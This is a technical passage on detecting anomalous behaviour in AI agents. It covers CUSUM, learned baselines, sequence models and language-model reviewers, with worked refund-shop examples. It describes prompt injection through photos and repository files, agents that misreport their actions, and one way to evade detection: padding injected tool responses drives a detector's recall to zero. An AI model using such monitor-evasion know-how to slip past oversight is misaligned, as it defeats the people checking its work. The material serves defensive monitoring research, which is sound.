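Which events to monitor depends on the agent. AWS's *AGENTSEC07-BP04 Behavioral anomaly detection and agent containment* suggests monitoring outgoing emails and lookups across customers for a support agent, and commands and code commits for a coding agent. It warns that generic thresholds produce false alarms or missed detections.

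Suppose the refund agent's tools normally deny 4 calls an hour, with a standard deviation of 2, and that the hourly counts are roughly normally distributed. Then customers start sending photos with hidden instructions, and the average rises to 7. The shop raises an alarm when a single hour's count is more than three standard deviations above the old average:

4 + 3 × 2 = 10

In an ordinary hour, the probability of exceeding 10 is 0.00135, so a false alarm occurs on average every 1 / 0.00135 ≈ 740 hours, or about once a month. After the rise, 10 is 1.5 standard deviations above the new average, so the probability of exceeding it becomes 0.0668 and detection takes 1 / 0.0668 ≈ 15 hours on average.

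The normal distribution makes this threshold look a little better than it is, because counts are whole numbers and tend to have a longer upper tail. If the denials are independent, a Poisson distribution fits better, and with an average of 4 it also has a standard deviation of exactly 2. The probability of 11 or more denials is then 0.0028, or one false alarm every 350 hours, and detection would take about 10 hours.

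### Adding up small deviations with CUSUM

The threshold looks at each hour separately. Counts of 8, 9, 8 and 9 in four consecutive hours would not trigger it, though together they are strong evidence of a change. E. S. Page (1954) addressed this problem in industrial inspection with the cumulative sum, or CUSUM:

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + xₜ − m − k)

- xₜ is the count in hour t, here the number of denied calls.
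- m is the normal average, here 4.
- k is an allowance subtracted every hour. The usual choice is half the rise one wants to detect, here 1.5.
- Sₜ is the running total after hour t, starting from S₀ = 0.
- h is the alarm level, here 8. The alarm sounds when Sₜ passes h.

In the shop, the total grows by the amount the count exceeds 5.5 and shrinks when the count is lower. In normal operation it falls by 1.5 an hour on average, so it stays near zero. After the rise in the count, it grows by 1.5 an hour. Without the reset to zero, a long quiet period would leave the total far below zero, and it would take time to climb back. *Sequential Change Point Detection for PSK Modulation Switching* (2026), a paper on radio signals, gives this delay as the reason for the reset.

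Here the change happens at the start of hour 5:

| Hour | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denied calls | 4 | 7 | 3 | 3 | 8 | 5 | 7 | 9 | 6 | 8 |
| Sₜ | 0 | 1.5 | 0 | 0 | 2.5 | 2 | 3.5 | 7 | 7.5 | 10 |

CUSUM raises an alarm in hour 10, although no single count exceeded the threshold of 10. Its running sum was last zero in hour 4, so the best estimate is that the change began in hour 5, and a reviewer can start reading the log there.

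Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, gives an approximation by Siegmund for the average time until an alarm. It expresses k and h in standard deviations, so here K = 1.5 / 2 = 0.75 and H = 8 / 2 = 4:

average time ≈ (e^(2Kb) − 2Kb − 1) / 2K², where b = H + 1.166

With no change, 2Kb is 1.5 × 5.166 = 7.749, and the formula gives about 2,050 hours, or 86 days, between false alarms. To calculate the time to detection, K is replaced by K minus the size of the rise, 1.5 standard deviations. This gives −0.75, and the result is 6.0 hours. CUSUM therefore detects this change in less than half the time the three-deviation threshold takes, with about a third as many false alarms.

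The shop can trade one quantity for the other by changing h:

| h | Average hours between false alarms | Average hours to detect the rise to 7 |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 450 | 4.7 |
| 8 | 2,050 | 6.0 |
| 10 | 9,230 | 7.3 |

Raising h by 2 adds 1.3 hours of delay and makes false alarms more than four times rarer. Because the delay grows linearly while the time between false alarms grows exponentially, a fairly high h is attractive unless an extra hour's delay would do serious harm. *FAST* (2026), a method for choosing which sensors to read, relies on a related guarantee. If a CUSUM adds up log-likelihood ratios, which measure how much better each observation fits the changed state than the normal one, an alarm level of log γ ensures an average of at least γ steps between false alarms. The shop's h of 8 equals 6 on that scale, which guarantees an average of at least e⁶, or about 400, hours between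 false alarms, well below Siegmund's estimate of 2,050.

Gary Lorden (1971) set the standard for comparing such tests. He fixed the average time between false alarms and measured the average delay in the worst case, when the timing of the change and the data before it delay detection the most. For CUSUM, the worst case is a total of zero when the change begins, and the 6.0-hour figure is for this case. Lorden proved that CUSUM is close to the best possible test when false alarms are rare. According to Bourazas, Moustakides proved in 1986 that no test is faster for the shift CUSUM is tuned to.

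That proof assumes that observations are independent and that the size of the change is known. If denied calls rose only from 4 to 5, the shop's CUSUM would take about 77 hours to detect the change, and the simple threshold about 160. If they jumped to 16, both would usually raise an alarm within an hour. Bourazas notes that operators often run the two together.

Dependence between hours can be a bigger problem. In Bourazas's example, a CUSUM set for one false alarm every 200 observations gives one every 38 if neighbouring observations have a correlation of 0.5. Hourly counts of denied calls in a shop would probably be correlated, because one busy hour tends to follow another. The usual remedy is to predict each hour's count from the previous ones and apply CUSUM to the prediction errors.

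### Change detection for language models and agents

Researchers have recently begun to use these methods on language models. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) treats monitoring a deployed model as a change-detection problem, and notes that a detected change may invalidate the calibration of other checks. Other papers look for changes within a single text. *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes* (2026) applies Page's test to a model's uncertainty over successive words or word fragments in a prompt, to find where text designed to break its safety training begins. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) looks for the point where a model's answer stops matching the facts.

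Dubey applied CUSUM to agents in a study of 2,823 runs. A small program learned from healthy runs to predict the next step, and a CUSUM added up its prediction errors. Across nine sets of real runs, this method detected 48% to 100% of loops, and it detected 66% to 86% of abrupt goal changes in four of the five sets that contained such changes. It detected at most 20% of cases where a tool returned the wrong document. Almost every monitor in the study missed slow goal changes. CUSUM can add up small deviations only if they show up in the measurement, and when an agent drifts slowly, each step still looks predictable from the one before.

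The settings did not transfer from one model to another. Dubey calibrated the monitor on Qwen2.5 7B, then used it on Llama 3.1 8B, where it raised false alarms on 75% of healthy runs and was no better than chance at ranking bad runs above good ones. It worked well after recalibration on Llama. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports a similar result for CUSUM rules tuned on GPT-4o-mini, which detected 6 of 18 drifting conversations on one other model and 1 of 18 on another. *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (2026) points to a general cause. Classical methods often set the alarm level by assuming a simple or known distribution for normal data, and no such distribution is available for the free text that language models read and write. A team that switches models should expect to measure m and the standard deviation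 again.

A baseline can also become outdated while the model stays the same. AWS recommends baselines that adapt to normal variation, but these can miss a gradual fault. In *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems*, Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt (2026) simulated five agents that learned from each other in a changing environment. A fixed baseline raised repeated alarms as the agents learned, while a baseline computed from the latest 200 steps mostly avoided them. The researchers then made one agent answer with a useless phrase up to 75% of the time. The chart with the moving baseline detected the fault when the agent reached that level within 10 steps. When the increase took 800 steps, the baseline shifted with it and the chart mostly stayed within its limits. Helm and colleagues conjecture that every monitor faces this trade-off between adapting to normal change and detecting gradual faults.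 An operator can at least keep a fixed baseline alongside the moving one and have a person investigate when the two diverge.

Changing the baseline does not help if the fault ends before evidence can accumulate. In a public collection of agent runs that Dubey also tested, 61% of failures ended within three steps of the first error, and the monitor caught only 5% of all failures when set to a false positive rate of 5%. The $450 refund is even harder to detect by counting denied calls per hour, because it is a single call that was not denied and so does not change the count.

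## Models that learn what normal agent behaviour looks like

Rules and counts find only the faults that somebody thought to look for. A program can instead learn a baseline from past traces and score each new run by how far it departs from the baseline. The operator then sets a threshold, for example one that 1% of known good runs exceed. This kind of detector doesn't need a list of possible faults, but it can find only those that look unusual in the data it receives.

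### Isolation Forest and autoencoders

The simplest input is a row of numbers for each run, such as orders looked up, refunds issued and seconds taken. Isolation Forest, which Fei Tony Liu, Kai Ming Ting and Zhi-Hua Zhou introduced in 2008, measures how easily random cuts separate one row from the others:

1. Draw a random sample of past runs, usually 256.
2. Choose a feature at random and divide the sample at a random value between that feature's lowest and highest.
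3. Divide each part again in the same way, until every run is alone or the tree reaches a depth limit.
4. Build about 100 such trees from different samples.

To score a new run, the program passes it down every tree and counts the cuts, h, along its path. If a branch stopped at the depth limit, the program adds an estimate of the cuts still needed. The score is

s = 2^(−E[h] / c(n))

where E[h] is the average over all trees and c(n) is the average path length expected in a tree built from n runs:

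c(n) = 2(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(n − 1)) − 2(n − 1)/n

For n = 256, c is about 10.25, so a run with an average path of 10.25 scores 0.5 and a run with an average path of 4 scores 0.76. Unusual runs have short paths because few other runs share their values.

The forest cuts one feature at a time and has no direct way to represent that refunds should match look-ups. Suppose the shop uses two features, orders looked up and refunds issued. The run that sent 40 refunds to one card had looked up a single order, so it is extreme only on refunds. The run for the honest customer with six damaged orders is extreme on both features. Cuts on refunds soon separate both runs from the rest, but cuts on look-ups separate only the honest customer's run, which may get the higher anomaly score as a result.

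An autoencoder can learn that relation. It is a neural network that compresses each row into fewer numbers and then rebuilds the row from them. Training on normal runs adjusts the network until the rebuilt rows are close to the originals. For a new run, the score is the reconstruction error:

error = Σ (xᵢ − x̂ᵢ)²

Here xᵢ is a number in the original row and x̂ᵢ is the rebuilt one. If look-ups and refunds were always equal in the training runs, the network can store both as one number, k, and rebuild every row as (k, k). It rebuilds the honest customer's row, (6, 6), exactly. The run with 40 refunds has the row (1, 40). The closest row the network can produce is (20.5, 20.5), so the error is at least 760.5.

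Smaller faults are harder to detect. A duplicate refund gives the row (1, 2) and an error of 0.5, but an agent that harmlessly looks up one order twice gives (2, 1) and the same error. The $450 refund for a $45 kettle gives (1, 1) and no error. The shop could add the ratio of refund to price as a feature, but anyone who thinks of that ratio could also write a rule that checks it directly.

With embeddings, the operator doesn't have to choose features, but standard outlier methods still did not work well on them in *Trajectory Guard* (Advani, 2026). Advani averaged the embeddings of all the steps in each run and tested several methods on the result. The test had 1,000 good runs and 836 that GPT-5 had corrupted by inserting one to three wrong steps. Methods were scored by F1, which combines precision P and recall R as 2PR / (P + R). Isolation Forest scored 0.53 and a one-class support vector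 machine, which draws a boundary around the normal runs, scored 0.55. Both are below the score of about 0.63 that flagging every run would have given. A variational autoencoder scored 0.69.

Advani blames the averaging, because one wrong step in a run of ten contributes only a tenth of the average. Averaging can't be the whole explanation, since Zavrak's best detectors also pooled embeddings and still ranked attacked sessions well. Those detectors were trained on labelled attacks, which probably helped them find the few numbers that distinguish an attack. An outlier method is trained without labels, so it can score a harmless change of topic as highly as an attack.

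### The order of calls

Counts and averages don't preserve the order of events. *A Low-Latency Fraud Detection Layer for Detecting Adversarial Interaction Patterns* (2026) describes attacks in which each request can look ordinary on its own. In one, the agent makes some harmless fetches, then reads something sensitive, then sends it outside.

A Markov chain is the simplest model of order. It records how often each call follows each other call. If the agent made 10,000 look-ups yesterday and checked the policy straight after 9,500 of them, the probability of that step is 0.95. An improbable step counts as surprising, and the surprise of a whole run in bits is

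surprise = −Σ log₂ P(next call | current call)

A normal refund goes from look-up to policy check (probability 0.95), from check to refund (0.6, because the other checks end in a refusal), and from refund to email (0.98). The surprise is 0.07 + 0.74 + 0.03 = 0.84 bits. If the agent skips the check and pays twice, it goes from look-up to refund (0.01), from refund to refund (0.005) and from refund to email (0.98). The surprise is then 6.64 + 7.64 + 0.03 = 14.3 bits. By this model, the second run is about 11,400 times less likely than the first.

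The honest customer with six orders is a problem here too. Suppose 3% of look-ups are followed by another look-up, and the agent looks up all six orders, checks the policy once, issues six refunds and sends one email.

| Run | Reconstruction error | Surprise in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary refund | 0 | 0.84 |
| $450 for a $45 kettle | 0 | 0.84 |
| Two refunds for one order, no policy check | 0.5 | 14.3 |
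| Six damaged orders, six refunds | 0 | 64 |
| One order, 40 refunds | 760.5 | 299 |

Surprise adds up over a long run, so the honest run gets a far worse score than the duplicate refund. Dividing by the number of steps barely helps, because the honest run averages about 5 bits per step and the duplicate refund 4.8. The autoencoder handles the six orders correctly but almost misses the duplicate refund, so the shop might reasonably use both the surprise score and the autoencoder.

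A Markov chain also predicts the next call from the current one alone. DeepLog, which Min Du and colleagues at the University of Utah published in 2017, uses a recurrent neural network to rank the likely next entries in a computer log, based on a window of recent entries. It raises an alarm if the actual entry is not near the top. LogBERT, by Haixuan Guo and colleagues (2021), hides some entries and predicts them from the entries on both sides. Because it uses later entries, it suits finished logs better than running ones. Both were designed for ordinary software, whose log messages follow a limited set of templates. Dubey's monitor applies the same idea to agents.

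Koohestani, Görpelioğlu and colleagues (2026), in *TriCEGAR*, add the agent's circumstances to the chain. At each tool call, their program records variables that the developer has chosen, such as the number of steps so far or whether the tests have passed. A decision tree groups these records by the tool that the agent tends to use next, and each group becomes a state. The program then estimates

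P(s, a, s′) = C(s, a, s′) / C(s, a)

where C(s, a) is the number of times the agent used tool a in state s, and C(s, a, s′) is how many of those calls led to state s′. The log-likelihood of a run is the sum of log P over its steps. A finished run is anomalous if its log-likelihood is more than z standard deviations below the average of past runs. With z = 2.33, this flags about 1% of normal runs if the log-likelihoods are normally distributed; otherwise the operator can take the threshold directly from past scores.

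The log-likelihood falls as a run gets longer, so a threshold set for finished runs doesn't work for a run still in progress. Koohestani and colleagues use checkpoints instead, for example after 10, 20 and 30 steps. At step 20, the program compares the current run with the first 20 steps of all past runs that got at least that far.

The TriCEGAR formula measures how unusual the result of a call is, but not how unusual it was to make the call. In the shop, refunding without a policy check scores 6.64 bits in the Markov chain. Under the TriCEGAR formula it could score zero, if refunds issued from that state have always gone through. An operator who wants to catch strange choices should also include the probability of the choice.

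The published trial is only a demonstration. Koohestani and colleagues generated 1,000 baseline runs of random file operations and 1,000 runs with injected anomalies. The program detected runs of abnormal length and runs with an unbalanced mix of reading and writing, but checking the mix also produced many false positives. They think some states cover too many different situations. The method is designed around splitting such states automatically, but this feature was still unfinished.

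### TraceAegis and Trajectory Guard

TraceAegis, which Liu and colleagues designed to work from a gateway's record of tool calls, learns both the order of calls and the conditions for them. One of their test agents directs patients to hospital departments. TraceAegis builds its profile of that agent in three steps:

1. It arranges the tools in levels, using the order of calls in normal runs. The tools that interpret symptoms come first and the departments below them. Orthopaedics and psychiatry share a level, because the agent may call them in either order.
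2. It splits each run into chains that go down through the levels. A patient with ankle pain and psychological distress produces an orthopaedic chain and a psychiatric chain.
3. A language model summarises all chains that use the same tools into a rule, for example that knee pain or arm pain leads to orthopaedics.

For a new run, TraceAegis first checks whether each chain has occurred before and then whether its conditions hold. Sending a patient with foot pain to the ear, nose and throat department fails the second check, even though many other patients have gone there. Splitting the run into chains should also help with the shop's six-order customer, because that run becomes a set of ordinary refund chains.

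Liu and colleagues tested it on this agent and on one that submits purchase requests for a car manufacturer. Each agent had 1,300 normal runs and 300 abnormal ones. Half of the abnormal runs followed an unfamiliar sequence, and half followed a familiar sequence with the wrong content, like the $450 refund.

| Language model | Clinic: model alone | Clinic: with TraceAegis | Purchasing: model alone | Purchasing: with TraceAegis |
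|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.850 | 0.965 | 0.842 | 0.932 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.865 | 0.948 | 0.648 | 0.936 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.666 | 0.814 | 0.512 | 0.739 |

The figures are F1 scores. The gain was largest on runs where the sequence was familiar but the content was wrong. On the clinic's 150 runs of that kind, DeepSeek-V3 alone missed 37 and TraceAegis missed 2. TraceAegis's precision and recall imply a false positive rate of about 3% in the clinic. When the researchers removed the levels, F1 in the clinic fell from 0.965 to 0.756, because the rules then mixed up separate medical visits.

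TraceAegis was also tested on a technology company's agent for finding security vulnerabilities. The company's testers hid instructions in a configuration file in a public code repository, and the agent wrote its report before verifying its findings. TraceAegis detected 132 of the 140 runs in which the testers had disturbed the agent's sequence of steps, a recall of 94.3%. Recall does not measure how many of the company's normal runs the detector would flag.

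Both test agents follow fixed workflows, which suits this method. An agent that researches open questions doesn't use its tools in a stable order, so most of its chains would be new.

Trajectory Guard, Advani's own detector, compares the task with the agent's plan. One small network turns the task description into 128 numbers. A gated recurrent unit, a network that reads a sequence one step at a time, turns the planned steps into another 128 numbers, and a decoder tries to rebuild the steps from these. Training reduces

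L = max(0, d(task, own plan) − d(task, other plan) + 1) + 0.5 × reconstruction error

where d is the distance between two sets of 128 numbers. The first term places each task closer to its own plan than to plans for other tasks. The second makes ordinary sequences of steps easy to rebuild. A plan can therefore score badly because it belongs to a different task or because its steps do not fit together. In one test, GPT-5 added a search for new apps to a list of changes to a phone contract, where every step was reasonable but one did not belong.

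The network learned from 5,752 good runs. On the GPT-5 corruptions, it had an F1 of 0.88 for one collection of runs and 0.94 for the other, far above the outlier methods. On a validation set, training with both terms gave 0.92, compared with 0.82 for only the first and 0.75 for only the second. F1 fell from 0.96 for runs of 2 to 5 steps to 0.87 for runs of 11 or more, because the network must compress the whole sequence into 128 numbers.

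Advani also tested Trajectory Guard on logs from two outside collections. It flagged 86% of 3,802 attacked runs in RAS-Eval and 92% of 184 failed runs in Who&When, a set of logs from multi-agent systems. Neither test set included normal runs, so these results cannot show that Trajectory Guard separates good runs from bad ones outside its training sources. A detector that flagged everything in an unfamiliar format would have had a recall of 100%. The F1 scores have a narrower problem because GPT-5 produced both the anomalies used to set the threshold and those in the test, which Advani acknowledges as a risk of circularity.

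Its speed is a clearer advantage. It takes 32 milliseconds per run on a GPU and 161 on a CPU, while the language models that Advani used as reviewers took 557 to 892 milliseconds. It can therefore check a plan before the agent acts without a noticeable delay. Isolation Forest took less than a millisecond, but its F1 score of 0.53 is too low for it to be much use.

### Detectors from later in 2026

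Most newer detectors still build on normal sequences. *Enforcing Benign Trajectories* (Dang, 2026) compiles records of verified runs into an automaton, a map of which call may follow which, and adds limits on the calls' arguments. The method is meant for agents with structured workflows.

*Agent-Sentry* (2026) blocks calls that are inconsistent with known legitimate runs. It also records whether each argument came from the user's prompt, a trusted tool or an untrusted one. This could catch the $450 refund. In normal runs the amount comes from the order tool, but an amount copied from small print in a photo has an untrusted source, and one with a misplaced decimal point has no source. The agent reports these sources with each call, so the shop would want to check them against the tools' responses.

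Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Skynet*, start from the observation that normal behaviour comes in several kinds. Their detector turns each run into a graph of steps and dependencies and represents the graph as a point, z. It groups the points of normal training runs around K centres, c₁ to c_K, and scores a new run by its squared distance to the nearest one:

S = min ‖z − c_k‖²

Several centres help when ordinary runs fall into separate groups. Suppose refund runs lie near 0 on a line and parcel enquiries near 10, and each run's score is its squared distance from the nearest centre. A single centre would be at about 5, so a strange run at 5 would score about 0 and look normal, while every ordinary run would score about 25 and look odd. With centres at 0 and 10, the strange run scores 25 and the ordinary ones score close to 0.

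Zhang and colleagues train Skynet only on normal runs and report high recall with a false positive rate below 1% on three public benchmarks. Their training runs come from a separate collection, ETO. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) audits eleven evaluations of agent detectors and lists Skynet's among those whose normal and anomalous test runs come from different sources. Part of Skynet's success may therefore come from telling the sources apart.

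*DriftNet* (2026) uses supervised learning on labelled hijacked runs. It embeds each step, and a transformer (the type of network behind language models) scores the run and marks the steps where the hijack shows. Its published F1 on unfamiliar tasks is 0.983. Abbasi and colleagues rebuilt it because its code was not public, and got an F1 of 0.973 in a similar test. Their version had an AUROC of 0.998 on AgentDrift, the synthetic benchmark they trained it on. On AgentDojo, which contains recorded runs of commercial models, its AUROC was 0.481, no better than guessing.

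Every detector trained on AgentDrift performed close to chance on AgentDojo, with AUROCs from 0.47 to 0.52. The same designs reached 0.74 to 0.996 when trained on AgentDojo itself, so the attacks there were detectable. The detectors trained on AgentDrift had learned incidental features of that data set. For example, the text "2026" appears in 74% of its normal training runs and 5% of its attacked ones. A language model that reviewed each action without training on either benchmark reached 0.93 on AgentDojo.

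An attacker can exploit such accidents. In AgentDrift, tool responses in attacked runs tend to be short. When Abbasi and colleagues added 1,200 characters to the injected responses, a sequence detector's recall fell from 68% to zero. They did not test whether an agent would still obey the padded instructions, but there is no obvious reason why it wouldn't.

### Why agents are hard to baseline

Keeping one detector for a year is like moving it to a different benchmark, but the change is more gradual. The company's agents get new tools, take on new tasks and run on new models, none of which the baseline covers.

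Abbasi and colleagues measured the effect of new tools by hiding tool names from detectors at test time. The detectors were trained on labelled attacks as well as normal runs, but a detector trained only on normal runs would have the same difficulty with a tool absent from its training data. They measured false positive rates at a threshold that flags 80% of the attacks in the training data.

| Detector | AUROC, all tools known | AUROC, no tools known | False positives, all known | False positives, none known |
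|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour only (run length, repeated calls and similar) | 0.830 | 0.830 | 28% | 28% |
| Behaviour and tool counts | 0.879 | 0.787 | 19% | 66% |
| Sequence network | 0.936 | 0.674 | 4.5% | 74% |

The detector that performed best on familiar tools performed worst on unfamiliar ones. The detector that used tool counts was no longer better than the behaviour-only one even when about half of the calls still went to known tools. The sequence network has an input for unknown tools, but no training run contained one, so training never gave that input a sensible value, and it pushed every run towards being classified as an attack.

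The researchers avoided much of this by training another copy of the sequence network with each tool name replaced by "unknown" 20% of the time. Its AUROC on familiar tools was 0.943, slightly higher than the original's, and fell to 0.794 when all the tools were unfamiliar. Its false positive rate stayed between 5% and 7% throughout.

New tasks reduced the detectors' performance less than new tools did. When Abbasi and colleagues tested on unseen tasks that used familiar tools, no detector's AUROC changed by more than chance could explain. Zavrak's detectors that didn't use text did much worse on new tasks, probably because those tasks didn't share the same tools, as the AgentDrift tasks in each domain do. A shop that extends its refund agent to exchanges might need only a modest update to its detector if the agent keeps the same four tools.

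Dubey found that changing the model can invalidate a baseline even when the tools and tasks stay the same. The provider of a commercial model may change the version behind a service, so the trace of each run should include the model version. Otherwise the operator may spend days looking for an attacker when the cause is a version change.

Agents also lack some of the habits that make people predictable. A refund at 3 am is suspicious if it comes from a clerk who works from nine to five, but the refund agent normally works all night. The hour can still matter because the shop probably gets fewer customers at night, so 400 refunds in the hour after 3 am may be odd even if 400 in the hour after noon are not. An agent that other programs call may not have even this daily pattern.

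### Bad runs in the training log

A fault in the training log does more damage when it is common. If 20 of 10,000 runs are bad, Isolation Forest's samples of 256 runs contain an average of one bad run for every two samples, and such runs remain easy to isolate. The outdated return policy affected 600 runs a day, so each sample contains about 15 of them, enough to form a group that the trees score as normal.

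Some detectors can learn to treat a fault as normal after seeing it once. In the TriCEGAR formula, if the agent has used a tool only once in a given state, the estimated probability of what followed is 1/1. An exact repeat of that step therefore adds nothing to the anomaly score, however strange the step was. Requiring a minimum number of observations for each estimate would fix this.

In Liu and colleagues' TraceAegis, new runs can add relations between tools but never remove old ones, so a rare but legitimate sequence stays in the profile when the researchers add data. If an attacker's run enters the training log, the detector will also accept that run's sequence of calls until someone deletes the run and rebuilds the profile, although the conditions on the calls' content may still catch a repeat.

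### Retraining and baselines for each role

The simplest response to drift is to adjust the threshold without changing the model. Abbasi and colleagues tried this when they moved detectors to a domain with entirely new tools. They took 200 unlabelled runs from the new domain and set the threshold so that the detector flagged the same share of runs as before. This cut the false positive rate of the detector with tool counts from 50–72% to 22–31%. With the same method at an attack rate of 2%, the sequence network's recall fell to 12–27%. A new threshold limits the number of alerts, but it does not improve how the detector ranks runs.

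Retraining can improve the ranking, but it needs enough data. If a step follows a particular call 1% of the time, a Markov chain needs about 2,500 observations of that call to estimate the step's probability with a standard error of 0.2 percentage points. The refund agent makes that many look-ups in six hours. A coding agent that makes the relevant call once a run, 20 times a day, would need four months, by which time it will probably be running on a new model. Until there are enough runs, written rules have to cover the steps whose probabilities the chain can't yet estimate well.

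A new tool, a new model or a rewritten instruction is a better reason to retrain the detector than a scheduled date. The shop could wait 30 days before adding a run to the training log, so that customers have time to complain and the bank has time to report disputed payments. It could then leave out the runs they reported. With this delay, the detector will keep flagging a legitimate change for a month. The shop should also keep a small set of known bad runs, such as the 40 refunds and the duplicate refund, and reject any new baseline that no longer flags them.

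One baseline for a whole company hides faults that would be obvious with a separate baseline for each agent. Suppose the shop has a second agent that pays suppliers and normally makes 40 payments in a run. If the refund agent made 40 payments in a run, that would look normal against a shared baseline, even though it is far outside the refund agent's own range.

A detector that has learned several kinds of normal behaviour also needs to consider which agent produced a run. If it only looks for the nearest kind, a refund agent that starts behaving like the payments agent will look normal. Skynet includes each agent's role in its graphs, and Zhang and colleagues train it to treat behaviour that does not suit the role as a violation. With a simpler detector, the shop can get much of the benefit by training one model per agent identity, as long as the agents do not share credentials.

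Splitting the log by role leaves less data for each baseline. A role with 2% of the shop's runs has 200 a day, so it would need about 12 days to collect the 2,500 observations that the refund agent collects in six hours. For a new role, the shop can start with narrow permissions and low payment limits, then relax them once the agent has its own baseline.

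## Language models that read agent traces

A language model can read a trace as text and judge whether the agent's actions were justified. It needs far more computation than a rule or a learned baseline, but it can detect contradictions between passages even when every number in the trace looks normal.

### How a model reviewer works

Suppose a customer tells the refund shop that the kettle in order 48213 works perfectly but she no longer likes the colour. The shop does not refund unwanted goods. The agent looks up the order, checks the policy on damaged goods, refunds $45 to the original card and sends an email. It enters "arrived damaged" as the reason on the refund form. The calls come in the usual order, so the Markov chain gives the run the usual 0.84 bits of surprise. The amount matches the price, so the rule on amounts does not flag it. A detector has to compare the customer's message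 with the agent's reason to find the fault.

A model reviewer receives three pieces of text:

- the trace, or a window of it if the whole trace is too long
- a written policy, such as "refund only if the customer reports damage or a missing item"
- an instruction that states what to check and how to answer

The model might return a suspicion score of 85 out of 100, the number of the suspicious step (3), and a reason: the agent recorded damage, but the customer wrote that the kettle works. If the shop's threshold is 70, the run goes to a person, who decides whether to reverse the refund. That person should check the reason against the trace, because a model's stated reasoning may not reflect how it reached its verdict (Mohammadi, 2026, *trajectory-judge*).

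The wording of the policy affects the verdicts as much as the threshold does. In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) gave five models the same traces under a strict policy and a lenient one, which differed in phrases such as "must not" and "should avoid". Switching from the strict policy to the lenient one changed 32% to 71% of verdicts, depending on the model, almost always from unsafe to safe. The researchers deliberately included many borderline traces, so the effect on ordinary traffic would probably be smaller.

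### Checking the reply or checking each step

Mohammadi tested reviewers on a simulated support desk that closely resembles the refund shop. The desk's written procedure is to verify the customer, look up the order, read the policy, confirm eligibility, refund the authorised amount or pass the case to a person, and reply. A script produced 100 correct runs, and a program created 300 faulty runs of six kinds, each by changing one step in a correct run. Qwen2.5 14B, an open model with 14 billion parameters, reviewed all 400 runs in two ways, first with only the customer's request and the final reply, and separately with every step, each of which it had to check.

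Four of the six faults left the reply unchanged. For example, an agent that refunds the right amount without confirming eligibility sends the same email as one that follows the procedure. The reply-only reviewer could not tell these runs from correct ones because it read the same text for both. It flagged 34% to 76% of the faulty runs, depending on the fault, and flagged the corresponding correct runs just as often. The step-checking reviewer flagged all 200 runs with these faults and none of the 100 correct runs, although with so few correct runs its true false positive rate could be as high as 3.6%.

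Mohammadi therefore recommends a measure that recall alone cannot replace:

Δ = share of faulty runs flagged − share of the matching correct runs flagged

A smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, had a recall of 99% but a Δ of about zero, because it flagged 397 of the 400 runs.

Detection depended on the model's instructions as well as on how much of the trace it was given. When the 14B model was given every step but told to judge only the reply, it still caught all 100 refunds that the agent had issued without the eligibility check or for the wrong amount. But it caught only 6 of the 50 runs in which the agent fetched the order a second time instead of reading the policy.

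One result suggests that a step-checking reviewer could miss the fault in the kettle case. In 50 runs, the program had added an invented promise to the agent's reply. The reviewer flagged all eight that offered a voucher but only one of the other 42. In one run, the reply told the customer that the agent had cancelled a subscription, though no tool result mentioned one. The reviewer found all six steps correct and approved the run with a confidence of 0.92. A shop that wants its reviewer to compare the agent's stated reason with the customer's message should ask for that comparison explicitly, perhaps in a separate call, though Mohammadi did not test a separate check.

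The faults were also artificial. When Qwen2.5 14B ran the support desk itself for 60 cases, fixed checks found 13 bad runs, and in all of them the agent had stopped too early. The step-checking reviewer flagged 6 of these 13, compared with 44 of the 50 early stops that the program had created.

### TrajAD

Mohammadi's reviewer had a written procedure to check against, but many agents do work that has none. In the TrajAD project, Liu and colleagues at Shandong University instead trained a small model on examples of good and bad runs. They defined three types of anomaly and made examples of each by damaging good runs:

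| Type | Example in the shop | How the researchers made it |
|---|---|---|
| Task failure: the agent reasons wrongly or takes a wrong action | It looks up order 48231 instead of 48213 | Replace the reasoning at one step with a flawed version, or change the tool or its arguments |
| Process inefficiency: the agent finishes the task with needless steps | It looks up the same order three times | Insert a loop or a detour |
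| Unwarranted continuation: the agent carries on when the task is impossible or already finished | The refund tool is down, and the agent tells the customer the money is on its way | Remove a tool or add conflicting constraints, or insert a "task completed" message and have the agent ignore it |

The good runs came from AgentBank, a public collection, and covered 13 tasks in mathematics, reasoning, programming, web navigation and simulated physical environments. A language model checked their reasoning and kept 34,436 of 37,625. The researchers then applied a method they call "perturb-and-complete":

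1. Choose a step t, usually in the middle of the run, and damage it in one of the ways above.
2. Have a language model write the rest of the run so that it follows from the damaged step. After a look-up of order 48231, for example, the agent would go on to refund the wrong customer.
3. Label the run as anomalous, with t as the first bad step.

The program chose the step, so nobody had to search for the error. The method produced 31,742 bad runs, which together with their originals form TrajBench, a data set of 63,484 runs. People who checked a sample of 500 agreed with the labeled type of anomaly in 96.2% of cases and with the labeled step in 94.5%.

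The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on these runs with low-rank adaptation, which leaves the model's original weights W₀ alone and trains two small matrices, A and B, so that each adapted layer uses W₀ + BA. This involved only 1.8% of the parameters. The resulting verifier reads a trace and writes a verdict and, if the run is anomalous, the number of the first bad step. On held-out runs from the same 13 tasks, it did much better than four models that had no such training:

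| Model | Precision | Recall | Macro-F1 | Error located |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-Mini | 67.8% | 28.5% | 30.7% | 3.3% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 68.6% | 64.7% | 64.2% | 9.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 76.2% | 69.6% | 67.9% | 5.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | 79.1% | 69.0% | 70.4% | 5.5% |
| TrajAD | 82.9% | 82.5% | 81.8% | 53.8% |

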